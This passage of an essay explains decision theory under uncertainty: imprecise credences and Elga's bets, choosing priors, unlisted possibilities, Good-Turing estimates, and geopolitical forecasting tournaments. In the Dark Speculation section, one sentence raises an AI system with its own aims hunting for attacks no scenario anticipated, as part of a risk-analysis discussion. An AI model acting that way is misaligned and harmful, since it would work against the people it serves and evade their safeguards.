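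Some of the rules make him do things that are harder to defend. Suppose he follows the worst-case rule and each extra dollar is worth the same to him. His ticket is worth $50 to him before the toss and $20 or $30 once he has seen the coin. If he knows someone will offer him $40 for it after the toss, he knows he will sell if he looks, however the coin falls. Before the toss he would rather keep the ticket, so he would pay up to $10 not to look. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, notes that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. But a manufacturer who followed Bewley's rule would look and keep the ticket, because $40 isn't better than the ticket under every distribution in his set. The problem here therefore comes more from the worst-case rule than from using a set of probabilities.

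### Plans that the news overturns

The chooser at Ellsberg's three-colour urn also changes her mind in a way she can foresee. If yellow pays on both bets, she prefers black before the draw but switches to red once she hears that the ball isn't yellow. She switches because some distributions in her set of probabilities make black unlikely. Those distributions also make yellow likely, which offsets the low chance of black before the draw. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she can no longer win on yellow, but the low chance of black remains.

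In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider published a condition on the set that prevents such reversals. The set must contain every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for what she will learn with another member's probabilities for what happens after each thing she might learn. Her worst case for the whole plan then always consists of her worst cases at each stage, so she has no reason to revise the plan halfway through.

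The condition has an odd result when applied to the urn. If 60 of the 90 balls are black, the ball is certain not to be yellow. If none are black, a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red. Combining these two certainties gives a distribution in which the ball is certain to be red. Another combination gives red a probability of only one ninth. Both conflict with the chooser's knowledge that exactly 30 balls are red. With the enlarged set, the bet on black or yellow has a worst case of zero, and the bet on red or yellow still has a worst case of one third. She now plans to bet on red and does so. Her choices are consistent over time, but she no longer chooses as Ellsberg's subjects did, and her set of probabilities no longer reflects the number of red balls, which was the only definite thing she knew about the urn.

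The condition makes sense when the unknowns at each stage are unrelated, as with draws from two urns that different people filled, but much less sense when one piece of knowledge covers both stages. The chooser can also commit to her plan. Or she can count what she stood to win on yellow when she evaluates the later bet, which is roughly how infra-Bayesian updating works.

### Elga's two bets

In his objection, Elga offers someone two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other, and tells her about both beforehand. She gets no new information between the bets, and her opinion of H doesn't change. She cares only about money, and each dollar is worth the same to her.

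| | H is true | H is false | Expected gain if H has probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25*p* |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 |

A Bayesian refuses bet A if her credence in H is above 0.6 and refuses bet B if it is below 0.4, so she never refuses both. Suppose instead that her credence runs from 0.2 to 0.7. Her expected gain then ranges from −$2.50 to $10 on A and from −$5 to $7.50 on B. It seems natural to let her take or leave each bet, but this allows her to refuse A, refuse B a moment later, and miss the certain $5 from taking both.

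Elga holds that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, and admits that he has no further argument for this. Levi accepted that a rational person might, and saw no obligation to use the same probability for both choices. Most people will side with Elga, since a person who refuses both bets does worse than if she had accepted both, whether or not H is true.

Elga then considers rules that would prevent the double refusal. She could act on the midpoint of her range, which is 0.45, but then she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. If her evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45, Elga says, it can't justify that price either. He first thought that someone who used midpoints would at least bet like a Bayesian, but withdrew this after the philosopher Sarah Moss gave a counterexample. The midpoint rule goes wrong, for instance, when she knows nothing about which of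 three candidates will win an election. If her credence in each runs from 0 to 1, she values a $100 ticket on each at $50, although all three together can pay only $100.

Her credence could instead narrow each time she acts. By refusing A, she would drop every probability below 0.6 and so accept B. But then a person who can't decide between a poncho and a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, although her clothes don't affect the weather. The bettor could also keep her beliefs unchanged and plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who has refused A and is now considering B. She cares only about money, and B offers her the same payoffs as if she had never been offered A, so he can't see how her earlier refusal could oblige her to accept B.

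The argument about Sally is strong, but it concerns someone who has already refused A. Sally knew that B was coming and could have seen A as the first half of a certain gain, so her mistake, if she made one, was refusing A.

### Which rules refuse both

Elga's paper listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow a double refusal. Elga later retracted this, crediting Seidenfeld, who had pressed the point by email, and Sahlin and Weirich, who defend the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. A worst-case chooser whose probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.7 can predict her response to B before deciding on A. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, whose lowest expected value is −$5, and end with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$2.50. She therefore accepts both.

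Chandler proved that the worst-case rule never leads to a double refusal, whatever the range, provided she is sure she will choose by the same rule next time, won't change her opinion of H, and will remember what she did. He thought Elga had given no reason to demand more. The idea behind the proof doesn't depend on the worst-case rule. Anyone who ranks all her options, and will rank them the same way a moment later, can expect that after accepting A she will end up with something she values at least as much as a certain $5. If refusing A would lead her to refuse B and get nothing, she will accept A. The weighted and smooth rules therefore pass the test as well.

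Rules that leave options unranked can fail it. Chandler's main example is a rule that permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose one distribution in the set makes H certain and another makes it impossible. The first can justify refusing A and the second can justify refusing B. Bewley's rule does worse, because it can require refusing both bets. If the chooser accepts A, that bet becomes her status quo, and adding B would exchange it for $5. If H has a probability of 0.2, A alone is worth $10, so she wouldn't add B. Knowing this, she compares A alone with nothing, finds that it isn't better under every distribution, and refuses it. She then refuses B for the same reason. She gets the $5 only if she can accept both bets as a package.

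Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that the important question is whether someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. They argue that she can, because Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Someone whose rule permits either answer to each bet can take both. But Bewley's chooser has to be able to consider the two bets together, which is a disadvantage of giving up a complete ordering. Still, Elga's bets don't establish his conclusion that credences must be precise.

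### How wide, and who decides

Elga's bets are not a problem for the worst-case rule, but his complaint about the midpoint rule applies to it too. A manufacturer who will pay at most $20 for a ticket on his extension must have a range that starts at exactly 0.2. In the original decision, he would extend the works if his range started at 0.41 but not if it started at 0.39. A Bayesian's choice depends on her prior in the same way. Someone who adopts a set because any single number would be arbitrary still has to choose exact ends for it.

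Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, thinks most people already accept imprecise probabilities without noticing, since nobody says that the chance of rain is 0.50496847. He thinks the remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be in each case. Defenders of wide ranges add that any precise credence would be highly arbitrary in some practical questions. A Bayesian can agree about the rain and treat the missing digits as rounding, as de Finetti did. But rounding can't explain a range from 0.2 to 0.7, so the disagreement is about cases where someone insists she can't narrow the range any further.

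A range can also be too wide to be useful. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that a credence covering everything from 0 to 1, which might seem right for someone with no evidence about a claim, prevents learning in certain cases. Suppose a player gives every probability between 0 and 1 to the hypothesis that a die is loaded to land on six half the time, and then rolls two sixes. The rolls multiply the odds of a loaded die by nine. A prior of 0.1 becomes 0.5, but a prior of about 0.001 becomes only 0.01. Every credence between 0 and 1 can be reached from some prior in her set, so her range is still everything from 0 to 1, and more sixes won't change that. If her range had been 0.2 to 0.7, the two sixes would have moved it to about 0.69 to 0.95.

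Plentiful evidence narrows the set, so the choice of theory matters less. According to *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Bayesians with one prior and those with a set of priors generally come to behave the same way in the long run. But the manufacturer may make only a few such decisions, and the government in its first crisis has no long run to rely on.

### Telling caution from pessimism

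If the manufacturer decides not to extend his works, he may be a worst-case chooser who puts the chance of the extension paying off anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, or a Bayesian who puts it at 0.3. We can't tell which from his choice, or from any one choice between two options. Suppose a worst-case chooser picks *f* over *g*. Under the distribution in which *g* does worst, *f* is worth at least as much as in its own worst case, which is at least as good as *g*'s worst case. A Bayesian with that distribution as her prior would therefore also be content to pick *f*.

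A third option can lead the worst-case chooser and the Bayesian to choose differently. Suppose the manufacturer can choose between 100 if the extension pays, 100 if it doesn't, and a certain 45. The lowest expected values are 20, 30 and 45, so the worst-case chooser takes the 45. No Bayesian would, because whatever her prior, one of the two bets is worth at least 50 to her. The difference disappears if he can toss a coin to choose between the bets. The coin gives him an expected 50 whether or not the extension pays, so he takes it, as a Bayesian with a prior of one half might.

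Comparing his choices from several menus is more reliable. We can ask him which chance on a roulette wheel he finds as good as a bet that the extension will pay, and which he finds as good as a bet that it won't. A worst-case chooser would answer 20% and 30%. A Bayesian's answers add up to 100% even if she is pessimistic about the extension, because lowering her probability of success raises her probability of failure by the same amount. Comparing the bets with a wheel instead of with money keeps a dislike of risk from affecting the result.

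Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested that a precise Bayesian can look like a worst-case chooser if she distrusts whoever is offering the bets. *Shady Gambles* (2008) considers a bet that pays $15 if a claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Someone with a credence of one half must apparently accept it. But if the offer itself lowers her credence below 0.4, she should refuse, and she may refuse the opposite bet for the same reason. Elga's version largely removes this motive, because a dealer who announces both bets in advance can't profit from knowing whether the claim is true.

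*A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) offers another explanation, in which an unknown parameter governs a person's income over many years. One business might have an even chance of a good year every year, whatever happened in earlier years, while another will have either all good years or all bad ones, with even odds. Both have the same chance of a good year next year. Someone who can save in good years and spend in bad ones will prefer the first business, because its good and bad years will roughly balance out and the second's won't. An outsider looking at one year at a time might think she has an irrational dislike of unknown odds, although she is an ordinary Bayesian. Knight made a similar point when he said that measured risks average out better than unmeasured ones.

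Paying to avoid information would be better evidence of a worst-case chooser, since a Bayesian who cares only about the outcome never gains by refusing free evidence. In a crisis, though, outsiders rarely see a government do this. A government that follows the worst-case rule and puts the chance of war between 0.1% and 10% will yield, and so will a Bayesian government that puts it at 2%. To tell them apart, a historian would need to know what each would have paid for small bets on war and on peace, which governments rarely record.

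## A wide prior, no prior, and possibilities nobody has listed

Knight's manufacturer didn't know whether his extension would pay, but he knew that it would either pay or not. A minister who says he has "no idea" how a first crisis will end may be worse off. He may have a credence in war that a little evidence would change a great deal. He may think several priors are equally reasonable and have no grounds for choosing one. Or he may suspect that the crisis could end in a way nobody in the room has thought of. These conditions have different effects on what he should do, though people tend to treat them as increasing degrees of the same ignorance.

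### The same odds, learned differently

Suppose a new machine turns out some share *f* of sound parts, and nobody knows what *f* is. Statisticians often describe a prior for such a share with a beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior spreads credence over the possible values of *f* in proportion to

*f*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *f*)^(*b* − 1).

The credence that the next part will be sound is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* sound parts and *t* faulty ones, Bayes' rule turns the prior into Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *t*), so the credence becomes (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *s* + *t*).

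Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it gives equal density to every share of sound parts from 0 to 1. Beta(1000, 1000) puts about 95% of its weight on shares between 0.478 and 0.522. Both give the next part an even chance of being sound.

| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1000, 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| The next part is sound | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The next two parts are both sound | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The next part is sound, after ten sound parts out of ten | 0.92 | 0.50 |
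| Value of inspecting one part before deciding whether to bet $100 at even odds that the next is sound | $16.67 | 2.5 cents |

Someone who maximizes expected utility will pay the same for a single bet on the next part whichever prior she holds. But the priors assign different probabilities to two parts both being sound, because with the flat prior one sound part is good evidence that the next will be sound too.

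That also explains the last row. Without an inspection, the even bet is worth nothing to either person. If she starts from the flat prior and the inspected part is sound, her credence rises to two thirds and the bet is worth $33.33. If the part is faulty, she declines to bet. The two results are equally likely, so the inspection is worth half of $33.33, or about $16.67. With the narrow prior, a sound part raises her credence only to 0.50025, so the inspection is worth about 2.5 cents.

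A narrow prior is sometimes better than a wide one. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, one speaker rejects a flat prior for the bias of a coin and suggests a narrow range, or a smooth curve from the same family as Beta(1000, 1000). A flat prior would ignore what we already know about coins, since ten heads in a row would raise the estimated chance of heads to about 92%.

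A wide prior also involves commitments. Beta(1, 1) makes ten sound parts out of ten as likely as five. Beta(0.01, 0.01) also gives the next part an even chance of being sound, but it puts almost all its weight on shares of sound parts near 0 or 1. Seeing one sound part therefore raises the chance that the next is sound to 99%. Both priors express very little knowledge of the machine, but they make quite different predictions about how its parts will vary.

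These tools let a Bayesian capture much of what Keynes called the weight of evidence. Two ministers may both put the chance of war at 2%, but if the rival called up its reserves, one would raise it to 30% and the other only to 3%. They'll make the same decision today, but the first has far more reason to spy on the rival's barracks. Representing this difference requires only an opinion about how the evidence bears on the question, not a long-run frequency.

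### Which cases to treat alike

The probabilities a flat prior gives someone who knows nothing depend on which quantity it is flat over. Schwarz illustrates the problem in *Simplicity and indifference* with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. A prior flat over edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. A prior flat over face area gives 1/4, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 cm² and the faces can be as large as 4 cm². A prior flat over volume gives 1/8, because the volumes run up to 8 cm³.

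Keynes had found the same problem with specific volume and density. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* explains that every version of Bertrand's paradox, the nineteenth-century family that includes the cubes, describes one set of possibilities in several ways and gets a different probability from each. The resulting priors disagree about the first bet, unlike the two priors for the machine. A ticket that pays $100 for a small cube is worth $50 to someone who spreads probability evenly over lengths and $12.50 to someone who spreads it evenly over volumes.

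The crisis has the same problem. Treating the cases as equally likely gives war a probability of one half if the cases are "war" and "no war", but one quarter if they are a retreat, a settlement, a blockade and a war.

Schwarz doesn't want to give up equal treatment entirely. If only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed a murder, and there is no other evidence, it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it was the gardener. But he shows that treating the wrong cases equally makes learning impossible. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and the first 100 we see are black. If every colouring of the flock was equally likely at the start, the next raven still has only an even chance of being black, and the chance that all the others are black is 1 in 2^900. If instead every *number* of black ravens from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely, the next raven has a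 101/102 chance of being black, and the chance that all the others are black is about 10%.

One could say that both of these priors favour nothing, but expressed as priors for the machine, they are at opposite ends of the range. Giving every number equal probability corresponds to the flat Beta(1, 1). Giving every colouring equal probability is even narrower than Beta(1000, 1000), because it amounts to certainty that each raven's colour is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin.

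One of several Bayesian replies is to favour simple hypotheses. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data, and gave shorter programs higher priors, with each extra binary digit roughly halving the prior. "All ravens are black" needs a much shorter program than a hypothesis that gives ravens an irregular mix of colours, so observing a hundred black ravens makes it much more probable than its patchy rivals. Schwarz points out that this restores a limited form of equal treatment, because hypotheses that specify all the data get the same prior if their shortest programs are equally long.

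However, the length of a program depends on the language, and any theory can be one letter long in a language built for the purpose. Schwarz thinks one language must be privileged but admits he doesn't know how to define it. Changing the language alters the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which a long run of data will outweigh but a single cube will not. Schwarz says it is completely unclear what the rule recommends for the cubes.

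Another reply makes the prior depend on the experiment. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed in 1979 that people who want the data to count for as much as possible should use the prior that the planned experiment will, on average, change the most. He called this a reference prior. It is the same whether the problem is written in lengths or volumes. But suppose someone is going to measure the next cube with a ruler whose small errors are the same size all along its scale. The reference prior is then very nearly flat in length, and the chance of a small cube is 1/2. If she is going to weigh the cube on scales with equally even errors, the prior is nearly flat in volume and the chance is 1/8. Her choice of instrument determines which of the puzzle's two answers she gets, although it tells her nothing about the factory. That is harmless for a laboratory that wants a neutral starting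 point for a long series of measurements, but it is an odd basis for a bet on one cube.

A subjective Bayesian will choose a prior, perhaps by considering how factories work. Length is the natural description if a machinist sets the edge length on a dial, and volume is if a foundry worker pours iron by weight. If she thinks these equally likely, her credence in a small cube is (1/2 + 1/8)/2, or about 0.31. Including area as a third equally likely description would lower it to 0.29. Because she has to bet at some price, she can use 0.31 without claiming that it is the only reasonable answer.

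Her reply is consistent. It is also sufficient where cubes keep arriving, because she can count the small ones and her starting point will stop mattering. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the principle remains undecided, because nobody has proved whether any set of rules could make its answers agree across descriptions. A proof wouldn't help with the crisis unless the rules also specified which description of a crisis to start from.

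### Looking before leaping

So far every possibility has been on the list. Savage's theorem assumes this, and Savage was clear about how restrictive the assumption is. In a passage that his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing a plan for one's whole life now, with an answer for every state the world could be in. Binmore stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world.

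*Making decisions in large worlds* describes a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap. Chess is a small world even though it has more possible games than anyone could write down, because its rules determine all of them. A crisis between two governments has no such rules, so it is not a small world.

Suppose a minister who intends to stand firm assigns a credence of 0.60 to his rival retreating, 0.38 to a settlement and 0.02 to war. The rival then blockades his ports, a move the minister had never considered. The probability of a blockade was zero under each possibility on his list, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. In less obvious cases, a learner whose list leaves out the truth can keep updating without running into this problem and become confident of something false.

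### Something else

The obvious remedy is for the minister to give, say, 5% to "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, and scale his other credences down to a total of 95%. His credences still add up to 1, and he no longer gives any event a probability of zero.

The difficulty comes when he gets new evidence. Suppose he hears that the rival has chartered a fleet of tugs, which would happen about one time in a hundred under the possibilities on his list. To apply Bayes' rule, he also needs the probability of the tugs given "something else". But "something else" doesn't describe a course of events, so it implies nothing about tugs. If he puts that probability at one in a thousand, his credence in the catch-all falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If he puts it at one half, his credence rises to about 72%, and he should throw away his list. The same news leads to opposite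 conclusions, depending on a number he has no way to work out.

He also needs to know how bad "something else" would be. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) give the unknown outcome a utility as well as a probability. In their example, two medicines can each succeed, fail, or have some long-term effect that nobody can yet describe. This makes nine possible states, only four of which can be fully described. A patient who fears the unknown gives it a low utility and may prefer the older medicine, because its long-term effects have had more time to appear. A patient who finds the unknown exciting gives it a high utility and may prefer the newer one.

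Karni and Vierø wanted people to be able to settle every bet in their theory, so no bet can promise the unknown outcome in a state where nothing unknown turns up. Their utility for the unknown describes an attitude, either fear or excitement. A patient can have such an attitude toward an unknown side effect, but it can't correspond to how bad the side effect will turn out to be, because she doesn't know what she is evaluating. Karni and Vierø also allow that a discovery may leave people feeling more ignorant than before. The discovery of DNA's structure, for example, opened up questions that nobody had been able to ask, whereas each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore.

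### When the list grows

According to *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), once the blockade has occurred to the minister, he should keep the ratios between his old credences. The paper's example is Columbus, who must have considered sinking, turning back, losing some ships and reaching India, but couldn't have considered finding a new continent. If a newly discovered possibility gets a credence of δ, each old credence *p* becomes (1 − δ) × *p*.

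Suppose the minister gives the blockade 0.10 before anything has happened. His other credences become 0.54 for a retreat, 0.342 for a settlement and 0.018 for war. A settlement is still nineteen times as likely as a war. The name comes from the fact that ordinary Bayesian updating would take him back to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 if he later learned that there would be no blockade.

The rule follows from conditions much like Savage's. The main one is that discovering a new outcome shouldn't change anyone's preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. The conditions don't fix δ, as Karni and Vierø acknowledge. They reply that Savage's theory doesn't fix the prior either, and that in both theories the number comes from the person's preferences. The comparison is fair, but it means that reverse Bayesianism can't help a minister decide how seriously to take the blockade.

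In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) look for an extra assumption that would determine the remaining credences once a person has δ. They assume that the results of different acts are independent, like the payouts of separate slot machines. Suppose the minister thought that standing firm carried a 2% chance of war and yielding carried none, and then realizes that yielding carries a 5% chance of war.

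| | Yielding brings peace | Yielding brings war |
|---|---|---|
| Standing firm brings no war | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 |
| Standing firm brings war | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 |

On this assumption, a rival that would fight if he stood firm is no more likely than any other to attack after he yields. That is hard to believe, because a rival that wants a war will probably find a reason for one either way. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that whether outcomes are independent depends on the acts. We can learn little about the danger of importing gas by ship from the danger of drilling for it, but the risks of catching HIV from needles and from sex both depend on how common the virus is. When outcomes are linked like this, a person also needs to know how they are correlated.

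Keeping the old ratios isn't always reasonable either. Thinking of a blockade may remind the minister that ships collide and captains fire on each other, which should make war more likely relative to a settlement. Discoveries often change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities as well as adding new ones, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't allow for that. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened the original theory in one respect by allowing a discovery to rule out states that the person had thought possible.

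### Counting the kinds seen once

There is one setting in which people can put a well-founded number on the unlisted. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught *N* moths, and *n*₁ species appear among them exactly once. Their estimate of the probability that the next moth will belong to a species she hasn't yet caught is

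*n*₁ / *N*.

To see why, imagine taking one moth out of the collection. Its species would be new to the rest only if it were the sole member of that species. The share of such moths is *n*₁/*N*, so that is how often the last moth she caught would have been a new species. More exactly, if species *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the moths in the wild, the average value of *n*₁/*N* is the sum over all species of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N* − 1), which is the probability that a moth belongs to a species missing from an earlier catch of *N* − 1. If 6 of 200 moths are the only ones of their kind, she should expect a new species about 3% of the time.

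She gets this number without a prior or a list of the missing species. But she needs many independent catches from the same population and a settled way to tell one species from another. The estimate also covers only the total, so she can't learn from it which species she has missed or whether one of them is poisonous.

Past crises don't meet these conditions well. If a historian sorts 40 crises by how they ended, and four endings occurred once each, the formula gives a 10% chance that the next will end in a new way. If she sorts them only into war and no war, it gives zero. If she counts every difference of detail, each ending is unique and it gives 100%. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of description, which also caused the trouble with the cubes. Two governments in their first crisis with each other also have no earlier crises between them to count.

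### Saying "I don't know", and writing stories

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, think people should stop looking for the missing probability. Their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) uses its title to mean uncertainty that nobody can resolve by finding out more or by deducing or observing a stable probability distribution. Summarizing the argument, Kay says that sensible people don't bet on most things, and that the rational response to uncertainty is usually "I don't know." In his view, repeating a calculation with many different guesses doesn't help, because different guesses at the same quantity don't make a probability distribution. He thinks people should instead ask what is going on, settle on a realistic story of how things will go, and make plans that would survive a departure from it. Such plans include spare capacity and keep a failure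 in one part from bringing down the rest.

Kay's main example is the coronavirus. Before it appeared, he and King wrote that we should expect an epidemic from a virus that didn't yet exist. Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. But the question sounds absurd partly because it is so specific. Asking for the probability that Knight's single house will burn on a single day sounds absurd for the same reason, yet insurers still price fire risk. It makes much more sense to ask for the probability of a pandemic somewhere in the next ten years, and a health ministry has to estimate that, at least roughly, before deciding how many ventilators to store.

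The virus was also on their list, since they had predicted something like it. The invention of the wheel, which Kay says nobody could have imagined beforehand, is a better example of an incomplete list. The term "radical uncertainty" covers both cases, but they need different remedies. People can argue about which records to count for a pandemic, whereas they had nothing to argue about before anyone had imagined the wheel. Kay's advice to build in spare capacity is good in both cases, and it is the best suggestion so far for dealing with possibilities nobody has imagined. But spare capacity costs money, and a government that can't guard against everything still has to judge which dangers most deserve the spending.

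Another response is to lengthen the list deliberately. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose this for the risks of advanced AI, where they think the main obstacle is that analysts can't list the harms they would assign probabilities to. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". One group writes a detailed scenario, and a second group, people with insurance experience, estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The first group then writes another scenario, and so on.

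The US Treasury already does part of this by asking insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the scenarios to be separate from those who estimate them, so that the estimators can tell the writers when a frightening scenario is very unlikely.

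Their model compares the result of this process with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't use scenarios. If a kind of catastrophe happens at a rate λ and costs ξ on average, and she would notice only a share π of it, her estimate of the expected loss is too low by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose the catastrophe happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion, and she would notice 30% of it. The expected loss is $200 million a year, and her estimate leaves out $140 million of that. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the estimators' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an estimate of something that has never happened can't be checked against reality, and they consider what follows if the estimators share the writers' fears.

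However many scenarios people write, their estimate leaves out the possibilities nobody imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may underestimate what is left. A count like Good and Turing's could help a little. If several teams worked separately and most scenarios appeared on only one team's list, another team would probably add new ones. But that is the chance of a new scenario, which may be very different from the chance of a new catastrophe, because writers find some dangers easier to imagine than others. The problem would be worse if an opponent, or an AI system with aims of its own, were looking for an attack nobody had written about, a possibility that Carpenter and colleagues also raise.

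### The first crisis again

Two governments might both put the chance that standing firm leads to war at 2%. One has known its rival for decades and holds a prior like Beta(20, 980). The other has never dealt with its rival and holds Beta(0.02, 0.98), so a single war would raise its estimate from 2% to about 51%. With the payoffs from the earlier sections, standing firm is better than yielding only when the chance of war is below 1%, so both yield. If each had instead stood firm twice without a war, the first would still put the chance at about 2% and yield the third time, while the second would put it at about 0.7% and stand firm again.

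This is a difference of degree. The arithmetic is the same for both, and for a new machine, but evidence about the crisis is riskier to gather. A government that yields learns nothing directly about what would have happened if it had stood firm, so the obvious way to narrow a wide prior is to stand firm and run the risk it wants to measure. It can watch how the rival behaves towards others, but then it has to decide how similar those crises are to its own.

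The lack of a privileged prior matters for that judgment. The adviser who says 0.5% and the one who says 2% may be counting different sets of past crises, as the people at the cube factory measured different things. Here too, the difference from John's case is mostly one of degree. The calculators for his heart disease differed by a factor of two, and the advisers differ by a factor of four. More records would bring the calculators' estimates together, but the advisers can expect hardly any more records. Keynes and Ramsey disagreed about whether the evidence makes one of the numbers right. That is the only question here that isn't a matter of degree, and it arises just as much for John's heart disease.

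Leaving a possibility off the list is a different kind of problem, because spreading credence over the listed outcomes, however widely, gives none to the missing ones. But it does less damage to the probability of war than it first seems to, because "war within a year" and "no war within a year" together cover everything that could happen, including blockades and things nobody has thought of. The minister can therefore always have a credence in war, and he can even raise it a little because he knows that some routes to war have escaped him. But even a good credence in war doesn't let him prepare for those routes, recognize their signs, or choose a response that has not occurred to him.

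## Whether one-off events can be forecast with numbers

A government that can't list every way a war could start can still have a credence in war, but that credence may be worthless. The best evidence that such credences can be useful comes from tournaments in which people put probabilities on one-off events such as elections, wars and treaties, and the organizers scored the forecasts once the results were in.

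The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the largest of these tournaments, proposes a test of the claim that unique events have no probability. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events*, he suggests grouping all the events that clever people call unique and seeing whether anyone can forecast them. If some people forecast them well year after year, he says, perhaps the events weren't so unique.

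### Scoring a probability

We can learn little about a forecast from a single result. If an adviser gives a treaty a 70% chance and it fails, she may have judged badly or been unlucky. With many forecasts, we can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *f* be a forecast, and let *x* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*f* − *x*)².

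The Brier score averages the penalties de Finetti used to measure belief, so a forecaster expects her best score when she states her real credence. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose parliaments vote on ten treaties and ratify seven.

| Forecasts | Results | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every treaty | 7 of 10 pass | 0.25 |
| 70% for every treaty | 7 of 10 pass | 0.21 |
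| 100% for five treaties, 40% for the other five | All of the first five pass, and 2 of the others | 0.12 |

The forecaster who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, because the treaties she gave 70% passed 70% of the time. But she could have done this by knowing how often treaties are ratified in general and nothing about any particular treaty. The forecaster in the last row is also perfectly calibrated, and she scores much better because she can tell promising treaties from doubtful ones. Statisticians call this ability resolution. A test of whether people know anything about one-off events has to measure both calibration and resolution.

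### The tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament among five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. IARPA asked, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, who would become president of Russia, and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

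*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and they could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to teams and some to a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them to look for similar past cases and average several estimates. Both the course and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. Because the assignment was random, the improvement from the course can't be explained by better forecasters choosing to take it.

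After the first year, the researchers put the top 60 forecasters, about 2%, into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if these people had merely been lucky. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that counts each error twice, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and superforecasters 0.25. In the last week, the scores were 0.26 and 0.07.

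Forecasters were also well calibrated, except at the extremes. When they said early on that they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which covers three years of the tournament, reports overconfidence of about 3%.

### Does the second digit mean anything?

Some intelligence officials accept that analysts can judge likelihoods but think that giving numbers implies more precision than the judgments have. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 of the tournament's questions between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the forecasts into a few equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. Seven categories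 roughly match official phrases such as "unlikely", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match reports that say only "we judge that" something is so.

| Number of categories | Increase in error, all forecasters: mean (median) | Increase in error, superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 3 | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 2 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

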